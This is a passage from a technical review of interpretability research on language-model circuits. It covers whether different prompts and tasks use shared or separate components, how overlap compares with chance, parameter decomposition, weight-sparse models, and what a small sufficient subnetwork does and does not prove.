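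Wu and Barez saw a similar pattern with a different method. They studied 50 sentences such as "The doctor said that", where GPT-2 small prefers "he" to "she" as the next word, and found a circuit for each. GPT-2 small preferred "he" by an average of 3.4 logits on the 27 sentences whose circuits had an NDF above 0.8, and by 3.1 on the other 23. They conclude that faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is more confident. But NDF divides the circuit's error by the gap between the original and corrupted prompts, and a stronger preference tends to widen that gap. The same error then lowers NDF less, which could produce some of the difference even if the circuits were equally good.

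## Whether different prompts use different parts

Prompts that need the same number of components may or may not use the same ones, as models A and B in the first section illustrated. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and every prompt needs exactly 100 of them. All prompts might share the same 100, each might have 100 of its own, or each might combine a core of 60 that every prompt uses with 40 others that depend on the prompt. The table compares these patterns for ten prompts, with each prompt's 40 additional neurons drawn at random from the 940 outside the core.

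| Pattern | Neurons for one prompt | Neurons that two prompts share | Neurons for all ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate parts | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Core plus additions | 100 | about 62 | about 391 |

If each prompt uses a shared core plus some neurons of its own, every new prompt reduces the number of neurons that static pruning can safely remove. Hou and colleagues' comparisons of masks and Kervadec and colleagues' comparisons of small subnetworks, covered in the last two sections, suggest that real models fall between using the same parts for every prompt and using entirely different parts for each.

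### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity from the previous section:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Even two random sets share something. If each holds $k$ of $N$ components, a component in the first set has a chance of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the expected number of shared components is $k^2/N$. Writing $p$ for $k/N$, the similarity expected by chance is about

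$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 1,000 share 10 on average and cover 190 together, so their similarity is about 0.05. In the core-plus-additions pattern, the similarity is $62/138 = 0.45$, about eight times higher. But if each prompt needed 500 of the 1,000 neurons, chance alone would give 0.33. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore strong evidence of sharing when each set holds a tenth of the components, but weak evidence when each holds half. If the sets hold different fractions $p$ and $q$ of the components, the similarity expected by chance is $pq/(p+q-pq)$.

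Low similarity is also hard to interpret, because a search may find a different sufficient set each time. Two prompts could score as low as the 0.3 that Wu and Barez found for versions of one prompt, even if the model processed them identically.

An average over many pairs of prompts can hide the pattern. Suppose half the prompts use one set of neurons and the other half use another, with no overlap between the sets. Half of all pairs then have a similarity of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 0.5, close to the 0.45 for a core plus additions. Counting how many prompts use each neuron distinguishes the two cases, because every prompt uses the 60 neurons in a core, whereas no neuron in the two separate sets is used by more than half the prompts.

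### The same head with different signals

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* warned that one task may not have one mechanism. The best evidence comes from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. The contributions to an attention weight that it removes, as the section on greedy pruning described, are called signals. They come from the way a head computes its attention scores. For a token at position $d$ attending to an earlier token at position $s$, the score before the softmax is

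$$A'_{ds} = x^{d\top}\,\Omega\,x^{s} = \sum_k (x^d\cdot u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(v_k\cdot x^s)$$

Here $x^d$ and $x^s$ are the two tokens' vectors in the residual stream, and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending token with a direction $v_k$ at the other token, and gives the pair a strength $\sigma_k$. The residual stream is itself a sum of component outputs, so the score splits further, into one term for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. A signal is what one component writes along one such direction. ACC++ builds a circuit from these signals:

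1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, find the signals that made it attend where it did, at both tokens.
3. Trace each signal back to the component that wrote it. If that component is a head, repeat step 2 for it.
4. Stop when no attention decisions remain to explain.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. For an average indirect-object prompt, its graph has 85 nodes and 154 links in GPT-2 small, 76 and 147 in Pythia-160M, and 87 and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ doesn't search for sufficient sets, so these counts are not estimates of $k$.

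The graphs for different prompts fall into families. In GPT-2 small, the family depends on the order of the names. The right answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name in both cases, but the signals that direct it have a negative cosine similarity between the two cases.

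In the second prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that ACC++ automatically labels "second item in parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final token, which leads the copying head to "Kelly". The same mark would pick out the wrong name in the first prompt, where the copying head instead responds to more general signals about repeated and parallel structure. Lists of the heads used in each prompt would not show this difference, because the copying head appears in both and so raises their Jaccard similarity.

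The descriptions of the mechanisms are less certain than the finding that they differ. A language model wrote each signal's label from passages in which that signal was strong, and an automatic check tested whether the label fitted those passages better than random ones. Labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The description of the second item is also based on one representative prompt per family.

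The families are unlikely to be search errors, because random errors would not line up with the order of the names. But what separates the families varies between models. In Pythia, circuits depend more on the wording, such as "working at the" or "commuting to the", and in Gemma the clusters for some wordings overlap. An earlier draft of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* concluded that the traces do not show a single circuit for the task. The 2026 conference version still reports well-defined clusters with different signals, and adds a comparison of four languages. The model reuses components across languages, but the signals are often specific to one language. More closely related languages have more similar circuits.

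The earlier draft also suggests why EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section, finds different circuits when the prompts change. If a new sample contains more prompts from one family, the average circuit will change even if every score is accurate.

### Five ways to add two numbers

Results on arithmetic are similar, and they don't depend on deciding which connections belong to a circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) scores each of the more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2b by the average change in performance when that connection alone is ablated. It does this separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits (one to eight) in each of the two numbers. It then compares the connections' rankings for different kinds of problem using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about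 0 for unrelated ones.

Sun links two kinds of problem when their correlation reaches a chosen threshold, then counts the resulting groups. A threshold of 0.6 gives roughly five groups, including one for problems whose two numbers are equally long, one for lengths one digit apart, one for a much longer first number, and one for a much longer second number. At 0.4, all the problems form one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, each kind of problem forms its own group.

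Sun takes the single group at 0.4 as a sign that some components matter for arithmetic in general, so that no two kinds of problem rely on entirely separate parts. A shared core plus additions would produce this result, but so could a chain of similarities. If the circuits for two-digit and three-digit problems resemble each other, and so do those for three-digit and four-digit problems, all 64 kinds can end up in one group even if those at the two ends of the chain have little in common. Rank correlation also gives every connection equal weight, so thousands of connections with hardly any effect can lower the correlation between two circuits whose important connections agree.

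The groups match a difference in behaviour. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change a sum, so a model with one general method should handle both orders equally well. Sun tested 1,000 problems of each kind and found that Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The groups are therefore less likely to be an artifact of the scoring method, but this doesn't show that the different circuits cause the errors.

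### Circuits that different tasks share

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that different tasks have much in common at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, even though prompts for a single task can have different circuits. The study computed a circuit for each example in six tasks and seven models. Examples of the same task shared many components, and ablating those components removed up to about 100% of the original accuracy. But ablating one task's circuit damaged another task about as much as ablating the other task's own circuit did.

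The tasks' circuits overlapped heavily. Some also had a smaller set of task-specific components, but these accounted for only a modest part of the performance. These results fit a shared core with task-specific additions. However, treating whole MLP blocks as units makes overlap more likely, because a model with 32 layers has only 32 of them. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks could use the same blocks but entirely different neurons within them.

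Finer units show less sharing, at least in a small model. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. (An encoder-decoder model reads the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another.) They then learned a mask for each operation over the individual numbers that the attention and MLP blocks output, replacing the removed ones with their means. The masks kept between 13% and 39% of these numbers. The table compares some of the similarities they measured with what the formula gives for random sets of the same sizes:

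| Operations | Shares kept | Similarity by chance | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy; echo (repeat the last symbol) | 13% and 15% | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Reverse; swap the first and last symbols | 16% and 16% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Append; prepend (join two strings in either order) | 34% and 39% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Copy; prepend | 13% and 39% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Most pairs had a similarity between 0.20 and 0.30, and all were above chance. Part of the excess may come from the position of the components rather than from shared functions. In the copy circuit's decoder, the blocks that read from the encoder keep 17% to 42% of their outputs, while most others keep 3% or less. If two circuits each kept 20% of the outputs in the same half of the blocks and 2% in the other half, random choices within each block would give a similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.06 for random choices across the whole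 network. This increase is too small to explain a similarity of 0.42.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other operations. Overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reversing and swapping are among the most similar, but the reversing circuit swaps correctly only 1% of the time, and the swapping circuit reverses correctly 27% of the time. Transfer can also work in only one direction. The circuit for repeating a whole string copies with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit never repeats a string correctly.

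Mondorf and colleagues tested modularity by combining two circuits, keeping every component that appears in either mask. The repeating circuit echoes with 6% accuracy and the reversing circuit with 0%, but their union reaches 78%. The researchers see some degree of modularity in this. But the union reverses correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. If the two operations used separate and independent parts, adding the repeating circuit should not stop the model from reversing. However, the removed components keep their average values from the repeating task, which may favour that task over reversing. The model also learned only these string operations, so its circuits may differ from those of a model trained on ordinary text.

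### Cutting one skill out of a model

If a skill has its own part of the network, removing that part should destroy the skill and leave other skills intact. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, was an early attempt to find such parts, but it compared activations without removing anything. It tested two OPT models on ten texts (four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code). Texts of the same type had more similar activations in some layers, but the post found no strong evidence for or against modularity. Similar activations show that the model represents two texts similarly, but it could do so with the same components it uses for everything else.

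Later forum experiments on OPT and Galactica, another family of models from Meta, did remove components. The researcher repeatedly pruned neurons and parts of attention heads that were more active on code than on general text, and tracked next-token accuracy on both. A separability score of 0% means both accuracies fell together, and 100% means one disappeared before the other fell at all. Larger models scored about 65% to 75%, and smaller ones 45% to 65%. Scores for separating Python from other programming languages were much lower, at 20% to 35% in the larger models. MLP neurons seemed more specific to a task than attention heads.

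These percentages summarise the shape of a curve. They are not shares of the model, and a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of coding ability depends on neurons used only for coding. A better choice of neurons might also give a higher score. The drop from code to Python is easier to interpret, since Python has much more in common with other programming languages than with English prose. The more two skills differ, the more they seem to separate, as would happen if each skill added neurons to a shared core and related skills had more of those added neurons in common.

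Michaud and colleagues report results that are less favourable to separation. In their task, a network receives a string of bits and has to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd. A few extra bits tell it which positions to check. There are six basic subtasks with no positions in common, split into two groups of three. Each group also has a combined subtask that requires all three of its sets of positions. By design, a network could have used a separate set of neurons for each group.

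Pruning a network for one skill usually didn't remove the other. Michaud and colleagues pruned the neurons that mattered least for one group's combined subtask, removing as many as they could while still being able to restore accuracy on it with a little more training. The pruned network could often regain some of its performance on the other group's combined subtask too. How entangled the two groups were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure did remove the unwanted skill. Separation therefore seems possible, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce it reliably.

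They give several reasons why a skill may not have its own neurons. The training objective doesn't reward a network for separating skills in this way. A network may also need to represent more features than it has neurons, so that features have to share them (the superposition hypothesis). And in some parts of the architecture, such as the residual stream, individual entries have no special status, so a feature can lie along any combination of them. When Michaud and colleagues continued training on one group with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could prune more neurons, and the other group's combined subtask did not come back. The penalty changed the weights, so this is evidence of what training can do rather than of how the original network was organised.

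Michaud and colleagues pruned MLP neurons and entries of the residual stream in Llama-3.2-1B to keep only the ability to predict Python documents. Removing neurons by their gradient scores made the loss rise quickly even at low sparsity. After moderate further training, pruning random components worked as well as pruning the lowest-scoring ones. They conclude that the model does not seem to have distinct "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that they can find with their scores.

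That conclusion is plausible, but the recovery training weakens the comparison because it can rebuild what random pruning destroyed. The scores also correlated only moderately with the effects of actual removal. Michaud and colleagues add that their pruning method is simple and that they didn't test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills. Python documents contain English comments, names and numbers, so even a highly modular model might need much of its network to predict them.

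### Dividing the weights differently

The copying head in GPT-2 small and the entangled neurons in the parity networks raise the same possibility, that the separate parts exist but don't coincide with heads or neurons. A small example shows how this can happen. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and the weight matrix below, which can be written as a sum of two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

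Suppose one kind of prompt always produces inputs with two equal entries, such as $(3,3)$, and another kind produces opposite entries, such as $(3,-3)$. Both kinds use both neurons, so a comparison by neurons gives a Jaccard similarity of 1. But the second part of the matrix turns $(3,3)$ into zero, and the first part turns $(3,-3)$ into zero, so each kind of prompt uses only one part and the similarity by parts is 0. If the inputs were $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, dividing the matrix by neurons would work better. The right division depends on the network's inputs, so researchers have to learn it from data.

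Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, apply this idea to a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, a matrix that reads the input along one direction and writes along one other. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, so the model itself does not change. Training the decomposition involves these steps:

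1. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by a factor between $g$ and 1. One with $g=1$ always stays fully on, while one with $g=0$ may be on, off or anything in between.
3. Run the model with these factors and measure the KL divergence from its normal output. Choose some factors at random, and others by searching for those that do the most damage.
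4. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions to keep the divergence small and the importance values low, with an extra penalty on subcomponents that matter for many inputs.

This is a stricter test than sufficiency. In the toy network from the first section, $v_1$ alone gives the right output when everything else is off. But turning on $v_2$ as well makes the output wrong, so the components other than $v_1$ can't all vary freely. By this standard, every component from $v_1$ to $v_5$ would count as important, and only $v_6$ would be unimportant. Requiring every such combination to work also makes the method less likely to create a separate subcomponent for each prompt, because those subcomponents would interfere with one another whenever the random factors switched several of them on.

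Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance exceeded a tiny threshold. A token needed 205 of them on average, or 2.1% of those alive. The share was lowest in the first layer (1.2%) and highest in the last (2.6%). A subcomponent has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 subcomponents have roughly 1% to 3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices combined.

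The reconstruction is far from perfect. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The reconstruction also fails the stricter test if the search for damaging factors continues long enough. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable. Still, the 2.1% share gives a noticeably worse model, and a faithful copy would presumably need a larger share.

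An average token uses 205 subcomponents, so a core shared by every token can contain at most 205, and at least 98% of the living subcomponents matter for only some tokens. This rules out a core that does everything, though half of each token's 205 could still be the same every time. The number alone would be weak evidence, because the penalty on frequent use favours this outcome. Better evidence is that the number of living subcomponents hardly changed when Braun and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many. Transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a set of simpler functions, tend instead to split their pieces into ever narrower ones when allowed more.

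The decomposition also suggests why attention heads gave mixed results. Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices have weights in all six heads of their layer. One such subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to the word "it". Braun and colleagues note that weights spread over several heads are only indirect evidence of a joint computation, but when they studied three attention behaviours more closely, they found that each involved several heads. Pruning one of those heads would damage several functions without completely removing any of them.

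### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network whose neurons are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. A mixture of experts, by contrast, has ordinary dense weights inside its blocks.

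They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over neurons, attention channels (the individual entries of a head's queries, keys and values) and the points where blocks read from or write to the residual stream. They replaced everything outside the mask with its average over the training text, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer). The circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

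The factor of 16 depends on defining a connection as a single nonzero weight between two parts that the mask keeps. Between ten neurons and ten entries of the residual stream, a dense model has 100 connections, while a sparse model might have only ten. So the sparse circuits could have many fewer connections without using many fewer neurons. Connections are still the right thing to count for someone who wants to understand a circuit, because each one needs an explanation.

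The comparison suggests that circuits are large and tangled partly because of ordinary training, not just because the tasks require it. It doesn't show that an ordinary pretrained model contains hidden versions of the smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues have begun to study this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, but they describe the results as preliminary. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train. Making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

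Even these circuits are not fully separate modules. The circuit that closes strings uses two MLP neurons and two attention channels. One neuron detects quotation marks and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention channels carry this information to the end of the string. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between these four parts and the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other kinds of code. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of the circuit keep a single clear meaning across all the training text.

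## What a small sufficient subnetwork does and does not prove

Many of the subnetworks in the previous sections came from searches that kept whichever mask preserved the answer. Because these searches use the answer to choose the mask, the mask itself can supply the answer. For example, a search might switch off everything except a few blocks that favour "Paris" whatever the prompt is. Those blocks are sufficient for "The capital of France is", but the full model does not recall the capital of France that way.

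### How much information a mask can hold

A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers if each attention block and each MLP block counts as one. The number of ways to keep 16 of them is

$$\binom{64}{16} = \frac{64!}{16!\,48!} \approx 4.9\times10^{14}$$

Specifying one of these masks takes $\log_2(4.9\times10^{14}) \approx 49$ bits. Specifying the right option in a four-option question takes only 2 bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. The choice of mask can therefore carry more than enough information to specify the answer.

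Let $q$ be the probability that a random mask gives the target answer, and $S$ the number of masks. If the masks were independent, the probability that at least one gave the answer would be $1-(1-q)^S$. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) use this reasoning in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* to argue that a large enough random network must contain a good subnetwork. If each mask gave a random token, about 3.8 billion masks would give "Paris", and about as many would give "Lyon". Even if only one mask in $10^{14}$ gave "Paris", about five masks would do so.

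The problem is much worse when every prompt gets its own mask. Choosing a single mask for 1,000 four-option questions involves only 49 bits of choice, while the answers contain 2,000 bits, so the choice of mask can explain very little of its success. Choosing a separate mask for each question involves 49,000 bits of choice, far more than the 2,000 bits in the answers.

This shows a risk but doesn't refute any particular result, because most masks may give nonsense. A model with three quarters of its sublayers off might nearly always predict the same few common tokens. In that case, no mask would give "Paris" unless the trained weights contributed much to that prediction. Masks that differ in one sublayer also tend to give similar outputs, so the outputs are far from independent.

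Matching the full distribution is also much harder than matching one token. For example, if a subnetwork had to assign each of ten tokens the correct probability from 100 equally likely values, that would take 66 bits, more than the mask can hold. Longer answers are also harder to match, since three unpredictable tokens already need 51 bits, although predictable tokens add much less.

It also matters how much the search used the output to choose the mask. Specifying a particular 0.1% of the five million connections in Kervadec and colleagues' example takes about 57,000 bits. But their search ranks connections by the size of the vectors they carry in the full model and measures the output only afterwards. It produces 26 subnetworks per prompt, and choosing among them takes less than 5 bits. ACC++, the tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, has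 only one setting to tune, an attention threshold, although it starts from components that raise the logit of the right answer. Greedy pruning gives the target more influence over the mask, because it compares the output with the target before every removal. Getting from 64 sublayers to 16 takes 1,944 comparisons.

An experimenter can estimate $q$ by testing random subnetworks of the same size, with the same mix of attention and MLP blocks. If a quarter of them choose the right option in a four-option question, finding one that does proves nothing. If 10,000 random subnetworks all fail, $q$ is probably below 0.0003, but many others could still work, since a $q$ of one in a million would leave 490 million that do.

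The comparison should also include as many random masks as the search tried. If the search beats the best of 1,944 random masks, its scores carry information about the network. But the search may still be moving towards an answer that the network would not have given, because a greedy search can approach any target in small steps.

### Masks on networks that nobody trained

Masks can supply more than a single answer. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers with random, untrained weights and changed them only by choosing which weights to keep and setting the rest to zero. One method keeps the weights that ended up large without changing sign in a trained copy of the network. Another learns the mask by gradient descent.

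The table gives test accuracy in per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both have ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%. Rescaling multiplies the kept weights in each layer to make up for the removed ones.

| Network | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, on MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
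| Six convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Random masks left the MNIST network's accuracy at chance, so the improvement came from the choice of mask. This is why Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. The network has 266,000 weights, so its mask can hold up to 266,000 bits, which is enough to store the labels of all 55,000 training images (about 183,000 bits). The masked network also classified new images correctly, so the mask did more than store the training labels.

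Ramanujan and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained network with slightly more weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Accuracy also improved when they made the network wider but kept the same number of weights in the subnetwork, which gave them more subnetworks of that size to choose from.

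The same thing happens in transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, learned masks for translation models with random weights. On a German–English test, the masked model had a BLEU score of 29.45, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, while a trained model scored 34.66. On a larger English–German test, the scores were 17.29 and 27.51. The best masks again kept half the weights.

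These masks select individual weights and are trained on a whole dataset, so they hold far more information than a mask over 64 sublayers. The results don't show that removing whole blocks from a random network can produce useful behaviour. But a search on one prompt has a much easier target, because it only has to get one answer right.

Searching for the same answers in a model with the same architecture but random weights would test whether the small subnetworks depend on training. If the search finds equally small subnetworks equally often, their size reflects the search and not what the model learned. If it almost always fails, the trained weights must be contributing. However, an untrained model spreads its probability over many tokens, so it would fail a test of the full distribution for a trivial reason. The comparison should therefore include the top-token criterion, or use trained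 weights shuffled within each matrix, which preserves their magnitudes.

### When removing heads improves the answer

Masking part of a trained model can also make it give answers that the full model does not. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single attention heads from four layers of each of four language models and tested every pruned model on 500 mathematics problems. Removing one head from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16%.

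They picked the best head using the same problems they used to measure the gain, so luck could explain much of that gain. Suppose a category has 40 problems, and removing any one of 48 heads changes the outcome on eight problems, with gains and losses equally likely. If the heads' effects were independent, the best of the 48 removals would show a gain of about six problems, or 15 percentage points, even though removing a head has no effect on accuracy on average.

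The researchers also trained a selector to choose which head to remove for a new question. It did better than choosing heads at random, especially with only a few attempts per question. But with more than one attempt, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, so the choice of mask again depends partly on knowing the answer.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, kept the two sets of questions apart. For each of three models and four tasks, they used this procedure:

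1. Remove each head on its own and measure accuracy on a discovery set.
2. Take the ten best heads and try every combination of up to three.
3. Fix the best combination and test it on questions that played no part in the choice.

Accuracy on the new questions rose in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where the model SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some gains are too small to mean much individually, such as SmolLM3's eight more programming problems solved out of 500. But if removal made no difference, 12 independent comparisons would all show gains only about once in 4,000 times.

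Nguyen, Bair and Kolter also prove, for a simplified attention model, that successful training can produce such heads. In this model, one task should ignore an input feature that another task should use. Training places the feature in particular heads, and removing those heads helps the first task and harms the second. They don't claim that this happened in the language models.

The same few heads help on many unseen questions, so in this case the mask isn't supplying individual answers. The gains show that a subnetwork can answer correctly without reproducing what the full model does. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the subnetwork's output with the full model's output, including the full model's mistakes.

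Searching for a separate path for each question finds many more right answers. Westerhoff and colleagues' search found a path to the right answer for 78% of the easiest mathematics problems that the full Qwen3-8B failed, and for 41% of the hardest ones it failed. Some of these paths may work mainly by shortening the answer, but the search can evidently reach many answers that the full model doesn't give.

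Searching for a subnetwork that produces a wrong answer would measure this more directly. For "The capital of France is", the target could be "Lyon" or an unrelated word such as "spoon". If the search finds a 16-sublayer subnetwork for the model's own answer on 95% of prompts but for an unrelated word on only 2%, its success mostly reflects the model. If it finds one for an unrelated word on 80% of prompts, finding a small subnetwork is weak evidence about the model. The experiment needs both kinds of wrong answer because plausible ones should be easier to reach, since the full model already gives them some probability.

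Testing the mask on other prompts can show whether the subnetwork uses the prompt at all. Some of these prompts should have a different correct answer, such as "The capital of Italy is" or the same multiple-choice options in a new order, because a mask that always produces "Paris" would pass on every paraphrase of the original question. If the subnetwork gets these prompts right, that is strong evidence that it computes the answer from the prompt. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might use other parts for Italy, but if the subnetwork still outputs "Paris", the mask was probably supplying that answer.

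Wu and Barez took circuits from other sentences, which provides some evidence of transfer, but they kept whichever scored best on the original sentence.

Transfer is unlikely to be perfect, however. In the image classifier that Chen and colleagues studied, the best substitute for a head stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild colour change, 50% after a horizontal flip and 17% on a different image. Flipping an image rarely changes what it shows, so the best choice of components seems to depend partly on details that don't affect the answer.

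### Several subnetworks for one behaviour

A subnetwork that passes all these tests may still be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and computes XOR ($\oplus$ in the first section), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each circuit as a separate network and kept those with perfect accuracy.

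They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations, and found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. Someone who found only one of these would have had no reason to suspect the others existed.

Most circuits in this network nevertheless fail. If every kept part must lie on a path from an input to the output, each neuron in the first layer is either absent or has one of 3 sets of inputs and one of 7 sets of outputs. That makes $(1+3\times7)^3-1 = 10{,}647$ possible circuits, and fewer than 1% of them compute XOR. A circuit that gave a random output for each of the four input patterns would compute XOR one time in 16, so assuming random outputs would greatly overestimate how many circuits work, at least in this network.

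Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. These counts include each interpretation of a circuit separately, so the number of subnetworks is much smaller. The figures are also underestimates, because the researchers left out circuits that kept more than 70% of the components.

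It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four gates, and a language model has to do far more with its components. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

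In language models, a circuit diagram depends a lot on the method used to produce it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG, the gradient method from the section on connections, with another scoring method called relevance patching. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. The comparison did not establish that both methods' circuits were sufficient, so one method may simply have chosen worse components.

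If a prompt has several sufficient subnetworks, that weakens the claim that the one someone found is "the" mechanism. It doesn't weaken a claim about size, because $k(x,\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest sufficient subnetwork, however many have that size. Two prompts could also have dozens each, including one that works for both, so searching for a shared subnetwork would be a better test of whether they need different parts than comparing subnetworks found separately.

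Repeating the search from different starts can help test whether a small subnetwork reflects a single mechanism. The experimenter might remove a few random components before each search. Suppose ten searches on one prompt each return 16 of the 64 sublayers. If they return mostly the same sublayers, a single mechanism becomes more plausible. If the sublayers differ, a small subnetwork still suffices for the prompt, but more than one such subnetwork exists.

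Sublayers that appear in all ten results may be necessary to the model. A given sublayer would have only about a one in a million chance of appearing in all ten random sets of this size. Greedy searches share the same biases, though, so some of the repetitions should use a different method.

### Sufficient without being necessary

A sufficient subnetwork may not be necessary, because models can self-repair and retrieve facts through alternative paths. Researchers usually test necessity by removing the subnetwork, but Wu and Barez found that removing even unfaithful circuits ruined performance.

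*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore compares each removal with the removal of a random set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

For example, if accuracy is 80% in the full model, 60% without the random set and 10% without the circuit, necessity is $(60-10)/80 = 0.625$. A value near zero would mean the circuit matters no more than other components. The study found each circuit using 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others. Necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks. It was low for Boolean logic, even though mostly the same components recurred across examples.

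As the previous section described, removing another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's.

But the neurons in these circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. Typically, only 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Different prompts may use different neurons, or the scores may be too noisy to identify the same neurons consistently.

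If the model still gives the answer after the removal, the subnetwork was not necessary, and the experimenter can search what is left for another one. Repeating this until no sufficient subnetwork remains shows how many separate ones the search can find. If the model no longer gives the answer, the full model depends on the removed subnetwork, but another subnetwork might still produce the answer when different components are switched off, as in the toy network.

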